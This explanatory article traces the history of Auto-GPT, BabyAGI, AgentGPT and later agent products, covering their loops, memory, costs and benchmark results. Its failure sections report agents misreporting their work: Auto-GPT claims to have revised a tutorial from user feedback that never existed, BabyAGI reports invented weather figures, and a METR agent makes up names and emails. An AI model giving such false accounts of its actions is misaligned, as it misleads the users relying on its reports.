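# Auto-GPT and the development of language-model agents

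## Where Auto-GPT came from and how it and its contemporaries worked

Auto-GPT is an open-source program released in March 2023 by Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer based in Edinburgh. It ran GPT-4, the language model OpenAI launched the same month, in a loop. A user typed in a goal, the model named an action such as a web search, and the program performed it and returned the result to the model, which then named another action. Within weeks Auto-GPT had become one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Similar programs, chiefly BabyAGI and AgentGPT, appeared around the same time, and developers had already been building simpler agents for some months with a library called LangChain.

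A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or save a file by itself. A *language-model agent* is a system in which the model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the *scaffold*. It writes the prompt (the text that goes into the model), keeps the records and runs the loop. It also contains the *tools*, which are functions such as a web search or a file write. The model calls a tool by writing its name in an agreed format.

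The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory is whatever text the scaffold puts into the next prompt. The model's *context window*, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), limits how long that text can be. The smaller version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, for the prompt and answer together. Much of the engineering in these programs was an attempt to work within that limit.

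### Agents before Auto-GPT

The basic loop was older than Auto-GPT. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", and LangChain's developers built their standard agent on it. LangChain described the steps in April 2023, in a comparison of the new agent projects. The user gives the agent a task. The model writes a "thought" about what to do, then names an action and its input. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output, called the "observation", to the text so far. It then feeds the longer text back into the model, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished.

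The order matters because each action can depend on the result of the previous one. To find the age of a city's mayor, for example, an agent must first search for the mayor's name and then use that name to search for the age.

LangChain's agents kept a list of every step in the current task and sent the whole list to the model with each call. This worked for questions that took a few steps. Auto-GPT's users set more open-ended, longer-running goals, and LangChain pointed out that sending the full list was no longer feasible for these.

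### Richards and the release of Auto-GPT

Richards originally planned to study astrophysics. In an interview, OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), he recalled switching to game development because a SpaceX post recommended it to people who liked both physics and computers. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Toran Bruce Richards*, lists a 2020 degree in game development from Edinburgh Napier University and early projects including a gravity simulator and a virtual-reality game. He then ran a small business that brought game technology to other industries, and whose clients included ecological centres and defence contractors.

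OpenAI's Davinci model convinced Richards that an AI revolution was close. He told OpenUK that he wanted AI that could "do things" and not merely predict the next word. He reasoned that one round of next-word prediction was a reasonable stand-in for a single "thought", and that ordinary programming, especially the techniques of games, could chain such thoughts into a "mind". Games offer a model for this because they also run in a loop, reading the player's input, updating the state of the game world and drawing the next frame. Richards rejected the story that he had made Auto-GPT in a month and described it as the outcome of many earlier projects.

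Richards first stated a narrower aim for Auto-GPT than the one that became famous. An early copy of the *Auto-GPT* README, the introductory page of the code, describes a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". A later copy of the *Auto-GPT* README says the program pursues "whatever goal you set", though the linked Twitter account for the AI was still named Entrepreneur-GPT. The loop had nothing to do with business, so Richards could easily broaden the description, which encouraged people to try the program on anything.

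He gave OpenUK a political reason for publishing the code. He argued that a large corporation that developed such technology in private would use it to automate away expensive jobs and keep the money, whereas open code would give individuals the same means as the corporation. This holds only for the scaffold, Auto-GPT itself, which anyone could copy for free under its permissive MIT licence. The model that did the reasoning belonged to OpenAI, and users paid for every call to it.

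The journalist Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, dates the upload to 30 March 2023. In Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, an interview from that spring, BabyAGI's creator, Yohei Nakajima, recalled that Richards had started work before him. He said Auto-GPT was slowly approaching 40 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) until Nakajima posted about autonomous agents, after which it "shot up". BabyAGI's README dates that post to 28 March, two days before the upload date Kahn gives. Both accounts can be true if Auto-GPT's code was already public in some form before the demonstration video of 30 March.

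*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), an early critique published by the search-software company Jina AI, reported that by 13 April the project had gathered 44,000 stars in seven days. By the time of Nakajima's interview it had passed 100,000, more than PyTorch, a library used for much of the world's deep learning. OpenUK put it at 156,000 stars and 49,000 forks in 2024. These figures measure curiosity better than use. Starring or forking a project takes one click, and a fork is just a personal copy of the code, so Richards overstated when he counted the forks as nearly fifty thousand projects building on his technology. Nakajima thought Auto-GPT became popular because the idea of autonomous agents had caught people's imagination, and they went looking for something more complete after they found that BabyAGI could not do much.

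### One cycle of Auto-GPT

At the start of a run, the user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Xiao reproduces one step from the log of an agent called VueGPT, whose role was to create websites with Vue JS, a toolkit for building web pages. Its task was to build a to-do-list application.

The scaffold put the name, role and goals at the top of a long fixed prompt. The constraints came next. One was that short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files immediately. A numbered list of commands and their arguments followed. A version from the first half of 2023 had twenty commands, including ones for searching Google, reading a website, handling files, running Python code, generating an image and sending a tweet, and one that did nothing. Four managed helper agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5 model and handled simple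 jobs. The prompt also told the model to criticise its own behaviour and to finish in as few steps as possible.

The last part of the prompt fixed the form of the answer. The model had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that a program can read, with one block for its thoughts and one for its command. VueGPT's reply shows what went into them:

- **Thoughts:** check whether Vue JS has an update, then start on the application.
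- **Reasoning:** the newest stable version has the latest features and bug fixes.
- **Plan:** look for updates, install any that exist, and otherwise go straight to the to-do list.
- **Criticism:** none.
- **Command:** a Google search for "VueJS latest version update".

Only the command had any direct effect. The scaffold printed the other fields and added them to the record, where they could influence later replies, but it did not check whether the plan was sensible or whether the next command followed from it. The self-criticism was also a field for the model to fill in, and in this case the model left it empty.

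Before running the search, the program paused for the user's permission. The user could type "y" to allow the command, "y -N" to allow the next N commands, "n" to quit, or a sentence of feedback for the model. An early copy of the main loop matches the log. It requires authorisation unless continuous mode is on or the user has approved steps in advance. The *Auto-GPT* README describes the same check with different on-screen wording (the user types "NEXT COMMAND"). Auto-GPT was therefore less autonomous by default than its reputation suggested. The scaffold added this check even though the fixed prompt told the model to make its decisions "independently without seeking user assistance".

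In continuous mode, Auto-GPT acted without asking the user for approval. The README advised against using this mode because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". The user could stop the agent by pressing Ctrl+C.

Once it had permission, the scaffold matched the command's name to a function, ran the function and added the output to the history. It also saved a record for later. The earliest code simply sent a "permanent memory" in full with each call, together with the recent messages. Later versions used *retrieval memory*, which puts back into the prompt only those old records that resemble the present situation. As sudoapps, in *technical dive into autogpt*, explains, the program sent each piece of text to an OpenAI service that turned it into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.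 To find relevant memories, the program made an embedding *q* of the current situation, compared it with each stored embedding *m*, for instance by the dot product

*q · m = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ*,

and inserted the texts with the highest scores into the next prompt. By default the records sat in a local JSON file. Users could choose Redis or Pinecone instead, two databases able to search embeddings, though the developers later dropped these as more than the job needed.

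The next cycle began with the fixed prompt, the retrieved memories and as much recent history as would fit. The cycles continued until the model issued the command "task_complete" or the user stopped it. GPT-4 itself never changed during a run, so Xiao overstates the effect of this repetition by likening it to a robot's ability to learn from its mistakes. A failed search left only a line of text, which could help later only if the scaffold put it into the prompt and the model used it.

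### BabyAGI

Nakajima was an investor at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital and did not consider himself a developer. In March 2023 he was following a trend called HustleGPT, in which people treated ChatGPT as a business co-founder and followed its instructions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he wondered, if people were only doing what ChatGPT told them, "could you just remove the person from that equation?" He gave himself a weekend to prototype an autonomous start-up founder. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI therefore both started as programs for running a business.

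He took the design from his own working day. He starts at the top of his task list, adds tasks as results and emails come in, and now and then puts the list in a new order. BabyAGI did this with three prompts, which Nakajima called agents although all three went to a language model through the same OpenAI service. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* contains a full reimplementation, and in outline the loop runs as follows:

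```
tasks = [first task]          # for example "Make a todo list"

repeat:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    context = names of the past tasks whose results best match the objective
    result  = MODEL: do this task, given objective and context
    save result in the vector database
    tasks   = tasks + MODEL: what new tasks follow from this result?
    tasks   = MODEL: put these tasks in a better order
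```

The reordering step began as a fix for duplicate tasks. Nakajima added a prompt to remove them, then thought the same call might as well sort the list.

The agent was limited because its execution prompt included the names of earlier tasks but not their results. Each result went into the task-creation prompt right after its task ended, and after that it affected the run only through the new tasks it led to. For example, an agent that looked up a figure in its second task could not use it in its ninth.

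The released version also had no tools. The execution step was one more call to the model, so BabyAGI could only answer its tasks in writing. LangChain wrote in the guide that the program could "generate and pretend to execute tasks". In the guide's sample run, the objective is a weather report for San Francisco. The model has no weather data, but it reports that it has gathered the forecast and gives a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, then 60 to 70 one task later. The prototype lacked tools too in Nakajima's best-known trial, in which he told it to make as many paper clips as possible, after the thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys humanity. Its first task was to create safety protocols, but it had only written that task on a list.

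BabyAGI did not use LangChain when Nakajima released its code, although some accounts say it did. He told Arize AI that his prototype used LangChain and could search the web and add to files, but that he "stripped out all of that" before the release because he wanted to show the framework in as few lines as possible. The *babyagi* README from early April gives the code's length as 105 lines, lists only the OpenAI and Pinecone services as requirements, and mentions a LangChain version as a possible future expansion. Kahn, however, names LangChain as a component of this whole family of agents, and *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, names it as a component of BabyAGI's standard version. The confusion probably comes from the document Nakajima circulated about the prototype, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*,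 which he had GPT-4 write from the code.

In a documentation page titled *BabyAGI*, LangChain's developers soon replaced BabyAGI's execution prompt with a ReAct agent that had a search tool. The task list stayed the same, but the agent could now search for the information each task needed.

### AgentGPT

To run Auto-GPT or BabyAGI, a user had to download code, install Python packages, get an API key from OpenAI and type commands into a terminal. AgentGPT, which the start-up Reworkd released in April 2023, required none of these steps. A visitor to its website typed a name and a goal for the agent, then watched the results appear in the browser.

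AgentGPT's design was closer to BabyAGI's than to Auto-GPT's. One prompt turned the goal into a short list of tasks, a second carried out a task, and a third proposed more tasks based on the result. The first public version could neither search the web nor store long-term memories, and its developer, Reworkd, listed both as planned features. Reworkd was paying for visitors' calls to the model, so it cut runs off after a few rounds unless visitors supplied their own OpenAI key. For many people this was the easiest way to see an agent at work, although they mostly saw a model writing about tasks.

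### How the four designs differed

The table compares the programs as they were in spring 2023. All of them changed quickly, and BabyAGI soon had versions that could use tools.

| | LangChain agent | Auto-GPT | BabyAGI | AgentGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Next step only | Next step only, with a written plan that the program does not enforce | Explicit task list, revised after every task | Explicit task list, extended after tasks |
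| Memory | Full list of steps in the current task | Recent history plus retrieved records | Names of related past tasks | Current run only |
| Tools | Whatever the developer connects | Built-in commands for web, files and code | None at release | None at release |
| Stopping rule | Model declares the task finished, or a set limit | Model issues "task_complete", or the user stops it | None; runs until the user stops it | No tasks left, a limit on rounds, or the user stops it |
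| Intended user | Developers building applications | Hobbyists at ease with a terminal | Developers wanting a simple base to extend | Anyone with a browser |

LangChain considered planning one of the most important of these differences. Auto-GPT, like the ordinary ReAct agent, planned one step at a time, while BabyAGI planned a sequence of actions, carried out the first and then updated the sequence. Every reply from Auto-GPT did contain a longer plan, but this was a passage of text that the model wrote afresh at each step, without necessarily keeping to the previous version. BabyAGI kept its plan as a list in the program's memory and always took the next task from the top. Designs that write out the tasks first and then work through them were later called *plan-and-execute*.

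LangChain's developers suspected that the list would help on complicated jobs by keeping track of the agent's progress. They had seen their own agents forget the original objective after a few steps, but they called the idea an intuition and their evidence anecdotal. A sample run in their documentation for the version with a search tool suggests a drawback. The objective was a short weather report for San Francisco, and the first task produced a usable report of sunny weather, 70 degrees and light winds. No part of the loop compared that result with the objective, so the program went on to research last week's precipitation and request graphs it couldn't draw. Within five tasks, the numbering on the list had reached 16.

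## Why the early agents failed

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI could often carry out a single step, but they rarely got enough steps right to finish a job. Reviewers who tried the programs in spring 2023 described in detail how particular runs went wrong, but their accounts don't show how often such failures happened. Researchers began publishing tests with fixed tasks and scored results that June.

A writer for Tom's Hardware tested both programs in April 2023 and could not find one practical use that either handled well. In the most successful session, the writer asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for a fictional web design company. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Auto-GPT had produced three HTML files with poor design and invented text.

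In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues examined four agents they had built at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The agents ran GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude in the same kind of loop as Auto-GPT. Each attempted 12 tasks, ranging from a file search to setting up a rented server. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, and 4 of those 9 were the file search.

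### Plans that did not fit the task

An agent has to break its goal into steps that its tools can perform. Xiao compared Auto-GPT's command list to a very simple programming language in which GPT-4 had to write the solution. The language had few functions, and GPT-4 was not good enough at dividing large problems into small ones. The scaffold did not check the plan, so the plan could contain steps that the program could not carry out.

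The most extreme example of this is BabyAGI's default objective, to solve world hunger. The task list that Tom's Hardware got included working with governments and setting up food banks. In a more ordinary case, one agent in METR's tests was asked to count the dogs in an image, and it set out to train its own image-recognition model on a dataset it had made up.

Some plans failed because the goal was too vague. The Tom's Hardware writer admitted that the website request left out most of what a designer would need, and that a human designer would have asked questions. Auto-GPT instead filled the gaps with generic text. Users could correct Auto-GPT midway by typing feedback whenever it asked for permission, so the writer's complaint that they could not correct an agent was not quite right. But they had to notice the mistake first, and they lost the chance to step in if they had approved the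 next 100 steps in advance.

### Forgotten work and repeated actions

Once a run's history exceeded the context window, the scaffold dropped older steps. Retrieval memory could bring some of them back, but the most similar records were not always the most useful. BabyAGI lost even more, because its execution prompt left out the results of earlier tasks.

Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 tutorials. BabyAGI listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial, then changed the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. One would expect this from a program that rewrote its list after every task and always took the top item.

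Splitting the work among several agents created another way to lose information. In METR's tests, an agent could delegate a job to a helper that started with an empty context, but it often left essential information out of its message, such as an account's login details.

Many users also reported that Auto-GPT got stuck repeating itself, and Xiao cites some whose runs were still looping after a whole night. After a failed command, the next prompt has the same goals, instructions and tools, and its history gains only the attempt and an error message. Because the text is nearly the same, the model is likely to give nearly the same answer. METR ran its agents at temperature 0, which removes almost all randomness from the model's choice of words, so chance was unlikely to break the pattern. For one of the four agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a loop.

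The agents often misread the record of their failures, so forgetting what they had already tried, a common explanation, cannot fully explain why they got stuck in loops. Three of METR's four agents had context windows of about 32,000 tokens or more, at least four times that of the smaller GPT-4, and loops occurred among them too. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents frequently blamed the wrong cause, for instance by concluding that their login details were invalid when the code contained a mistake, and then changed the wrong thing or nothing at all on the next attempt.

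### Invented results and false finishes

A language model can write "I tested the tutorial" without ever issuing a command to test it. Once that sentence is in the history, the model may treat it as a fact in later steps.

Auto-GPT invented user feedback when a Tom's Hardware writer had it write a Windows tutorial. It proposed testing the draft on a sample group of users, and the writer agreed out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received". There had been no users, and the text had barely changed. In the website session, the writer had said that the company did not collect data, but the finished privacy policy listed personal information it might collect. In a METR task that required finding a company's new employees, one agent made up names and email addresses.

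The programs could not reliably detect when a job was finished. Auto-GPT stopped when the model issued "task_complete", so the same model that might have made mistakes also judged the result. BabyAGI had no test for completion. When a writer who tried both programs asked it for five Windows topics, it kept adding more until the writer pressed Ctrl+C. With Auto-GPT, the writer had listed "stop" among the goals as a precaution.

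A wrong judgement could also end a search too soon. METR asked its agents how many valid votes were cast in Austria's 2022 presidential election. One agent did not scroll far enough down the Wikipedia page to see the results, so it decided to wait until they were out.

### What a run cost

OpenAI charged for each call by the token. Xiao estimated the price of a step in April 2023, when GPT-4 with the 8,000-token window cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. If a step filled the window, with 80% of it prompt and 20% output, the cost was:

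- **Prompt:** 6,400 tokens × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.192
- **Output:** 1,600 tokens × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.096
- **One step:** $0.288
- **Fifty steps:** $14.40

The 50 full-context steps are an assumption. Xiao says a small task commonly took about 50 steps but gives no data, and not every step filled the window. The VueGPT reply that Xiao reproduces is only a little over 100 words, or perhaps 250 tokens with its formatting. With full prompts and replies of that length, 50 steps would have cost a little over $10.

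Tom's Hardware, by contrast, suggested that a request might cost less than a cent. That is possible with the cheaper GPT-3.5, but one cent bought only 333 prompt tokens from GPT-4, too few even for Auto-GPT's standing instructions. Xiao's figure is therefore best read as a high estimate for a 50-step GPT-4 run. A user could spend more, because a run stuck in a loop could go on for far more than 50 steps.

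Xiao also complained that Auto-GPT could not save a successful series of actions as a function and run it again with a different input. A user who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay the same amount again for a Thanksgiving recipe, even though only the name of the holiday had changed.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard even for an agent that is usually right. Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p*, and that the agent cannot repair any error. The chance of finishing correctly is then *pⁿ*. With a 95% success rate and 50 steps,

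0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

so the agent finishes about 8% of its tasks.

The ability to repair errors makes a large difference. If the agent catches and corrects 80% of its mistakes, the effective success rate of a step rises to 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.99, and

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The same agent now finishes about 61% of its tasks. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of Auto-GPT.

Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one step does not affect the chance of success at another. Loops violate this assumption. If each attempt at a repair had an independent 80% chance of working, three attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. But an agent that issues the same wrong command three times has in effect made one attempt. Invented results also violate the assumption, since one false entry in the history makes later steps more likely to go wrong.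 The formula also treats every step as essential, which makes its estimate of success too low, because a useless web search may waste money without spoiling the answer.

### Auto-GPT's scores in controlled tests

Two research groups tested Auto-GPT directly in 2023. Their results describe an early version of the program running that year's models.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. One of its six authors worked at AutoGPT. A typical question asks how many patients were enrolled in a clinical trial, as listed on a US government website. Each question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark it. Level 1 questions generally need no more than five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and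 tools.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

Auto-GPT answered one of the 245 Level 2 questions correctly (0.4%), while GPT-4 without tools averaged about six. Across all three levels, Auto-GPT answered just under 5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 alone just over 4%. The loop and its tools therefore barely raised the overall score, although Auto-GPT took about forty times as long as GPT-4 on Level 1.

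GPT-4 did much better than Auto-GPT when a person picked its plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) for each question. This suggests that Auto-GPT was weak at choosing and using tools, but the two systems also had different tools and prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Mialon and colleagues thought Auto-GPT's poor results might be due to the prompt and settings it sent to GPT-4, and they called for a new evaluation. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions.

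The other test was more favourable to Auto-GPT. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested it in two simulated environments. One of them, WebShop, is an online shop with about 1.2 million products from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as a faux-leather folding storage box of a certain size, and must buy an item that matches it in every respect, including price. With GPT-4, Auto-GPT succeeded on 24% of 50 requests, while a smaller model trained to imitate examples of shopping scored 22.7%. The gap is less than one purchase in 50, though the paper presents it as a win for Auto-GPT.

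ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. Auto-GPT with GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5% of 134 games, compared with 30.6% for a model trained by imitation, even though Auto-GPT was limited to 35 steps and the other model was allowed 50. Auto-GPT succeeded in only 7.5% of games with GPT-3.5 and 8.2% with Claude.

These environments were easier for an agent than the open web because they offered a small set of valid actions and responded immediately to each one. Yang and colleagues also gave Auto-GPT one to three worked examples of how to use the tools, after finding that it did poorly with instructions alone. The program that most people downloaded would probably have scored lower.

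ALFWorld also provides some measured evidence of false finishes. With Claude, Auto-GPT finished 79% of the games, but only about 10% of those correctly. The paper's table should be treated with some caution because its GPT-4 figures are inconsistent. Finishing 58.2% of games and getting 62.8% of those right would give a success rate of 36.5%, not the reported 48.5%.

The same experiments also gave Auto-GPT suggestions from imitation-trained models. In ALFWorld, the imitation-trained model often got stuck itself, and one of its logs consists mostly of the command "go to cabinet 2". Its suggestions cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 7.5% to 3.0%, and Yang and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 get stuck on the repeated advice. GPT-4 usually ignored bad suggestions, and its score rose slightly. Repetition in the prompt can thus lead a weaker model into a loop, which is a risk for any agent that rereads its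 own failed attempts.

### Why AutoGPT dropped vector databases

Auto-GPT's developers first tried to deal with forgetting by storing more. The program supported four databases for embeddings: Redis, Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate. Later in 2023 the project removed support for all four.

According to AutoGPT's official documentation page *Memory*, work on the memory system had made the databases incompatible with it. RogerWoods writes in the blog post *AutoGPT gives up vector databases, Do we still need them?* that the maintainer Reinier van der Leer had asked in May 2023 what value the different storage options added, so the developers had doubts about the databases before they removed them.

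Xiao had already set out the practical case against vector databases in April. A vector database speeds up searches of very many records, but a 50-step run produces only about 50. Even with 10,000 records, an ordinary program could compare the current situation with every one in under a second, while a single call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds, so a faster search could hardly shorten a run. At Xiao's price, the steps needed to produce 10,000 records would also have cost $2,880.

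Nor did a faster search address the failures themselves. It returned much the same records sooner, and the model could still misread them.

### Which failures persisted

Several of these failures reappeared in later agents built on different software. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) tested the frameworks TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen (unrelated to AutoGPT) on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. They ran each framework with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and 104 of the 204 runs failed. That rate is a poor measure of agents in general, because the researchers had left out tasks that no agent could solve.

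Three of the researchers read the logs of the failed runs and sorted the causes into 19 types. Many are familiar from 2023. Planners divided tasks badly, proposed steps that the other parts of the system could not carry out, or repeated the same failed sub-task. Large web pages pushed earlier parts of the conversation out of the context window. In one run, an extra space in a column name caused an error. The agent tried another method but kept failing until it reached its limit on rounds.

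One run halted when a planner asked the user to confirm a method that the instructions had already specified. This was the reverse of the failure Tom's Hardware had complained about.

Extra attempts helped only up to a point. TaskWeaver's success rate rose quickly between the third and tenth rounds but barely increased after that. Lu and colleagues recommended that agents stop early when they detect a repeated, unresolved error.

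A limit on rounds at least caps the bill, and most agent frameworks now offer one, but developers do not always apply it properly. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned. The scan may have missed others.

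The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In one project, the program requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it can read the reply. In another, an assistant published by Nvidia, the program responds to an empty reply by adding a corrective message to the prompt and calling the model again, so the prompt grows each time. In 26 of the 68 cases, whether the program stopped depended on the model's output, much as it did in Auto-GPT.

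Hou and colleagues examined code rather than observing runaway agents, so their figures show where endless loops are possible, not how often they happen. They also excluded cases where an agent keeps working without making progress but the code alone cannot reveal it. Limiting the number of rounds does not solve that problem. The agent that had trouble with the column name stopped when it was supposed to, but without an answer.

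## What later products and research took from Auto-GPT

A product can resemble Auto-GPT without being influenced by it, since both may have taken their loop from ReAct or from LangChain's agents. The best evidence of influence is a developer's own account of starting from Auto-GPT. Open use of the program, such as testing it, is also easy to confirm, but it is weaker evidence of influence on later designs.

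Claims about Auto-GPT's influence are harder to judge because the name is ambiguous. By mid-April 2023, Fortune (2023) was using "AutoGPT" for a category of open-source software, with BabyAGI as one popular version. Someone who credits "AutoGPT" may therefore mean the general idea of an autonomous agent rather than Richards's program. Richards himself made a very broad claim, telling OpenUK that AutoGPT "instantly inspired a plethora of projects and services" now known as AI agents.

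### Gumloop

Gumloop, which sells software for automating office work with AI, is the company that traces back most clearly to Auto-GPT. In a history of the company, its founder recalls finding Auto-GPT on Reddit in late April 2023 and asking it to plan a trip to Italy. The itinerary was generic and poorly researched, but the founder still thought the program would change the world.

Many people on Auto-GPT's Discord server could not install the program. Gumloop's makers put the latest release on a cloud server, built a simple web page for it and launched within three days. They found their first users by sending links to people asking for help on Discord.

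A few days later, users began complaining that Gumloop did not work. Each time the team investigated, they found that Auto-GPT had failed at the task. They added file support, a history of runs and a choice of vector databases, but users gradually stopped returning. Some had paid $12 for a run that repeated the same Google search. At Xiao's price, $12 would buy about 40 full-context steps.

The founder estimated that 95% of users' requests had no chance of success. The estimate was not based on a count, and it comes from a company that sells the alternative. It also partly reflects the users, who asked for very specialised jobs without knowing what the program could do.

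The founder concluded that these users had particular workflows in mind and did not need an agent to invent the steps. Gumloop therefore let users define the steps themselves, at first through a drop-down menu, and called a model only where a step needed one. Gumloop got its first users from Auto-GPT and learned which failures to avoid, but it dropped the open loop in which the model chose each next step.

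### Reworkd and the later BabyAGI

AgentGPT has a looser connection to Auto-GPT. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, AgentGPT's makers created its code repository on 7 April 2023, about a week after Auto-GPT's release, and tagged it "autogpt" and "baby-agi". They clearly saw AgentGPT as the same kind of project, but the tags are not evidence that they reused anyone's code.

AgentGPT attracted more than 500,000 users within weeks, its co-founder Shrestha recalled in *Reworkd Raises $1.25M in Pre-Seed Funding* (2023). But the founders decided that a general-purpose agent "wasn't feasible" with the language models of the time. After months of customer calls, they turned to collecting data from websites.

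The post is dated July 2023, but BetaKit's *YC-backed Reworkd secures $1.65 million CAD to build AI agents* (2023) describes Reworkd as developing an agent platform that same month. Reworkd probably revised the post later, so the change of direction took longer than the date implies. On Product Hunt's *Reworkd* page, the founders mention "many micro pivots".

Reworkd's customers supplied a list of websites and the fields they wanted from each. According to Y Combinator's *Reworkd*, the company's agents explored a site and wrote a program to extract its data. Ordinary code could then do the routine collection, and the model was needed again only when the site changed. This avoided the repeated cost that Xiao had complained about in Auto-GPT.

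Reworkd raised $2.75 million in July 2024, bringing its total funding to $4 million, as co-founder Shrestha (2024) announced in *Reworkd Raises Seed Round, Bringing Total Funding to $4M+*. Another co-founder, Subedi (2025), reported in *March Product Update* that anyone could now sign up for the scraping tool. A notice above that April 2025 post gives the product's closing date as 6 February 2025, two months before the post, so the intended year was probably 2026. Y Combinator, an early investor, still lists Reworkd as active, with a team of one. AgentGPT's code has been frozen since January 2026, according to *Reworkd AI vs AgentGPT* in the product directory AI Tools Atlas.

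Nakajima later moved BabyAGI in a direction similar to Reworkd's. The newest version of *babyagi* keeps a database of functions and tracks which ones depend on others. Given a request such as emailing someone a sports score, the agent checks whether an existing function will do. If not, it divides the job into small parts, writes a function for each and stores them for later requests. An experimental feature also invents tasks that a user such as a salesperson might set, and writes functions for them in advance.

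Unlike the original, this version can write and run code. Nakajima warns that the self-building features may not work as intended. He was developing the project alone, on nights and weekends.

### From the generalist agent to the AutoGPT Platform

Investors backed the original idea before Richards changed it. A company formed around Auto-GPT in 2023 and hired most of the project's maintainers, according to AI Engineer's *AutoGPT*. In *The Future of Work*, Richards, Naihin and van der Leer (2023) announced a $12 million investment from the venture firm Redpoint and said they wanted to build the world's best open-source generalist agent. Richards told OpenUK that Redpoint's history with open source was one reason for choosing it.

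In the same talk, Silen Naihin said that commercial use required 100% reliability, not 99%, because one wrongly sent email could lose a contract. At 99% reliability, an agent that sends 100 emails a day would get one wrong each day on average. The team had no method for reaching 100%.

The company launched a different kind of product, the AutoGPT Platform, in September 2024. In the announcement, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, Richards (2024) defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow that you design". The user connects blocks, each of which performs one action, such as sending an email, calling a language model or choosing between two branches. Some workflows contain no AI, so an agent in this sense may be an ordinary program. Richards had arrived at much the same design as Gumloop.

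He gave reliability as one reason for the design and promised constraints that would "guarantee reliable and predictable task execution", but he published no measurements to support this. He also wanted people without programming skills to be able to build agents that would run continuously in the cloud and start whenever a chosen event occurred. Earlier that year he had predicted to OpenUK that the technology would become indispensable to people all over the world in 2024, but in November the company was still asking customers to join a waiting list.

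Richards also put the Platform's code under a more restrictive licence than Auto-GPT's, the Polyform Shield licence, which bars use of the code in competing products. Most of the repository kept the MIT licence. One of his examples of a forbidden use was a service that gives outsiders direct access to the Platform. Gumloop had started by offering that kind of access to the original program. The change limits Richards's earlier argument that open code would give everyone the same means as a large corporation, although people can still run the Platform themselves for free.

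AutoGPT's *Introducing Agent Blocks* (2024) goes further in rejecting the original design. The company said Auto-GPT was held back by the need to be a generalist, and proposed building systems from specialised agents. In its example, one agent collects sales prospects, another finds their email addresses, a third writes personal messages and a fourth creates the drafts. A year earlier, Naihin had used a spreadsheet of sales leads to illustrate the opposite idea, that a user should just ask for the finished result in a chat.

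The original program became AutoGPT Classic. Its developers describe it as an experiment that has "concluded its initial research phase", warn of known security vulnerabilities and direct new users to the AutoGPT Platform.

Since then the company has brought back much of the original way of working. With AutoGPT's *AutoPilot*, a user describes a workflow in a chat, and the assistant builds it or runs individual blocks without building a workflow. A January 2026 release gave the decision-making block an "agent mode" with "autonomous tool execution loops", so a fixed workflow can contain an open loop (AutoGPT, 2026). Another release that month added human review for blocks that require approval, a check similar to the permission prompt in the 2023 program (AutoGPT, 2026).

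The company now sells a team of AI "Experts" in areas such as sales and content, coordinated by an assistant called Otto. AutoGPT's home page lists the basic plan at $50 a month and advertises "No workflow canvas required", though the visual builder remains for people who want to define the steps. Customers choose which accounts each Expert can use and how much it can spend without approval. In 2023, Naihin had argued that agents would need root access, or unrestricted control of a computer, to do everything a person does.

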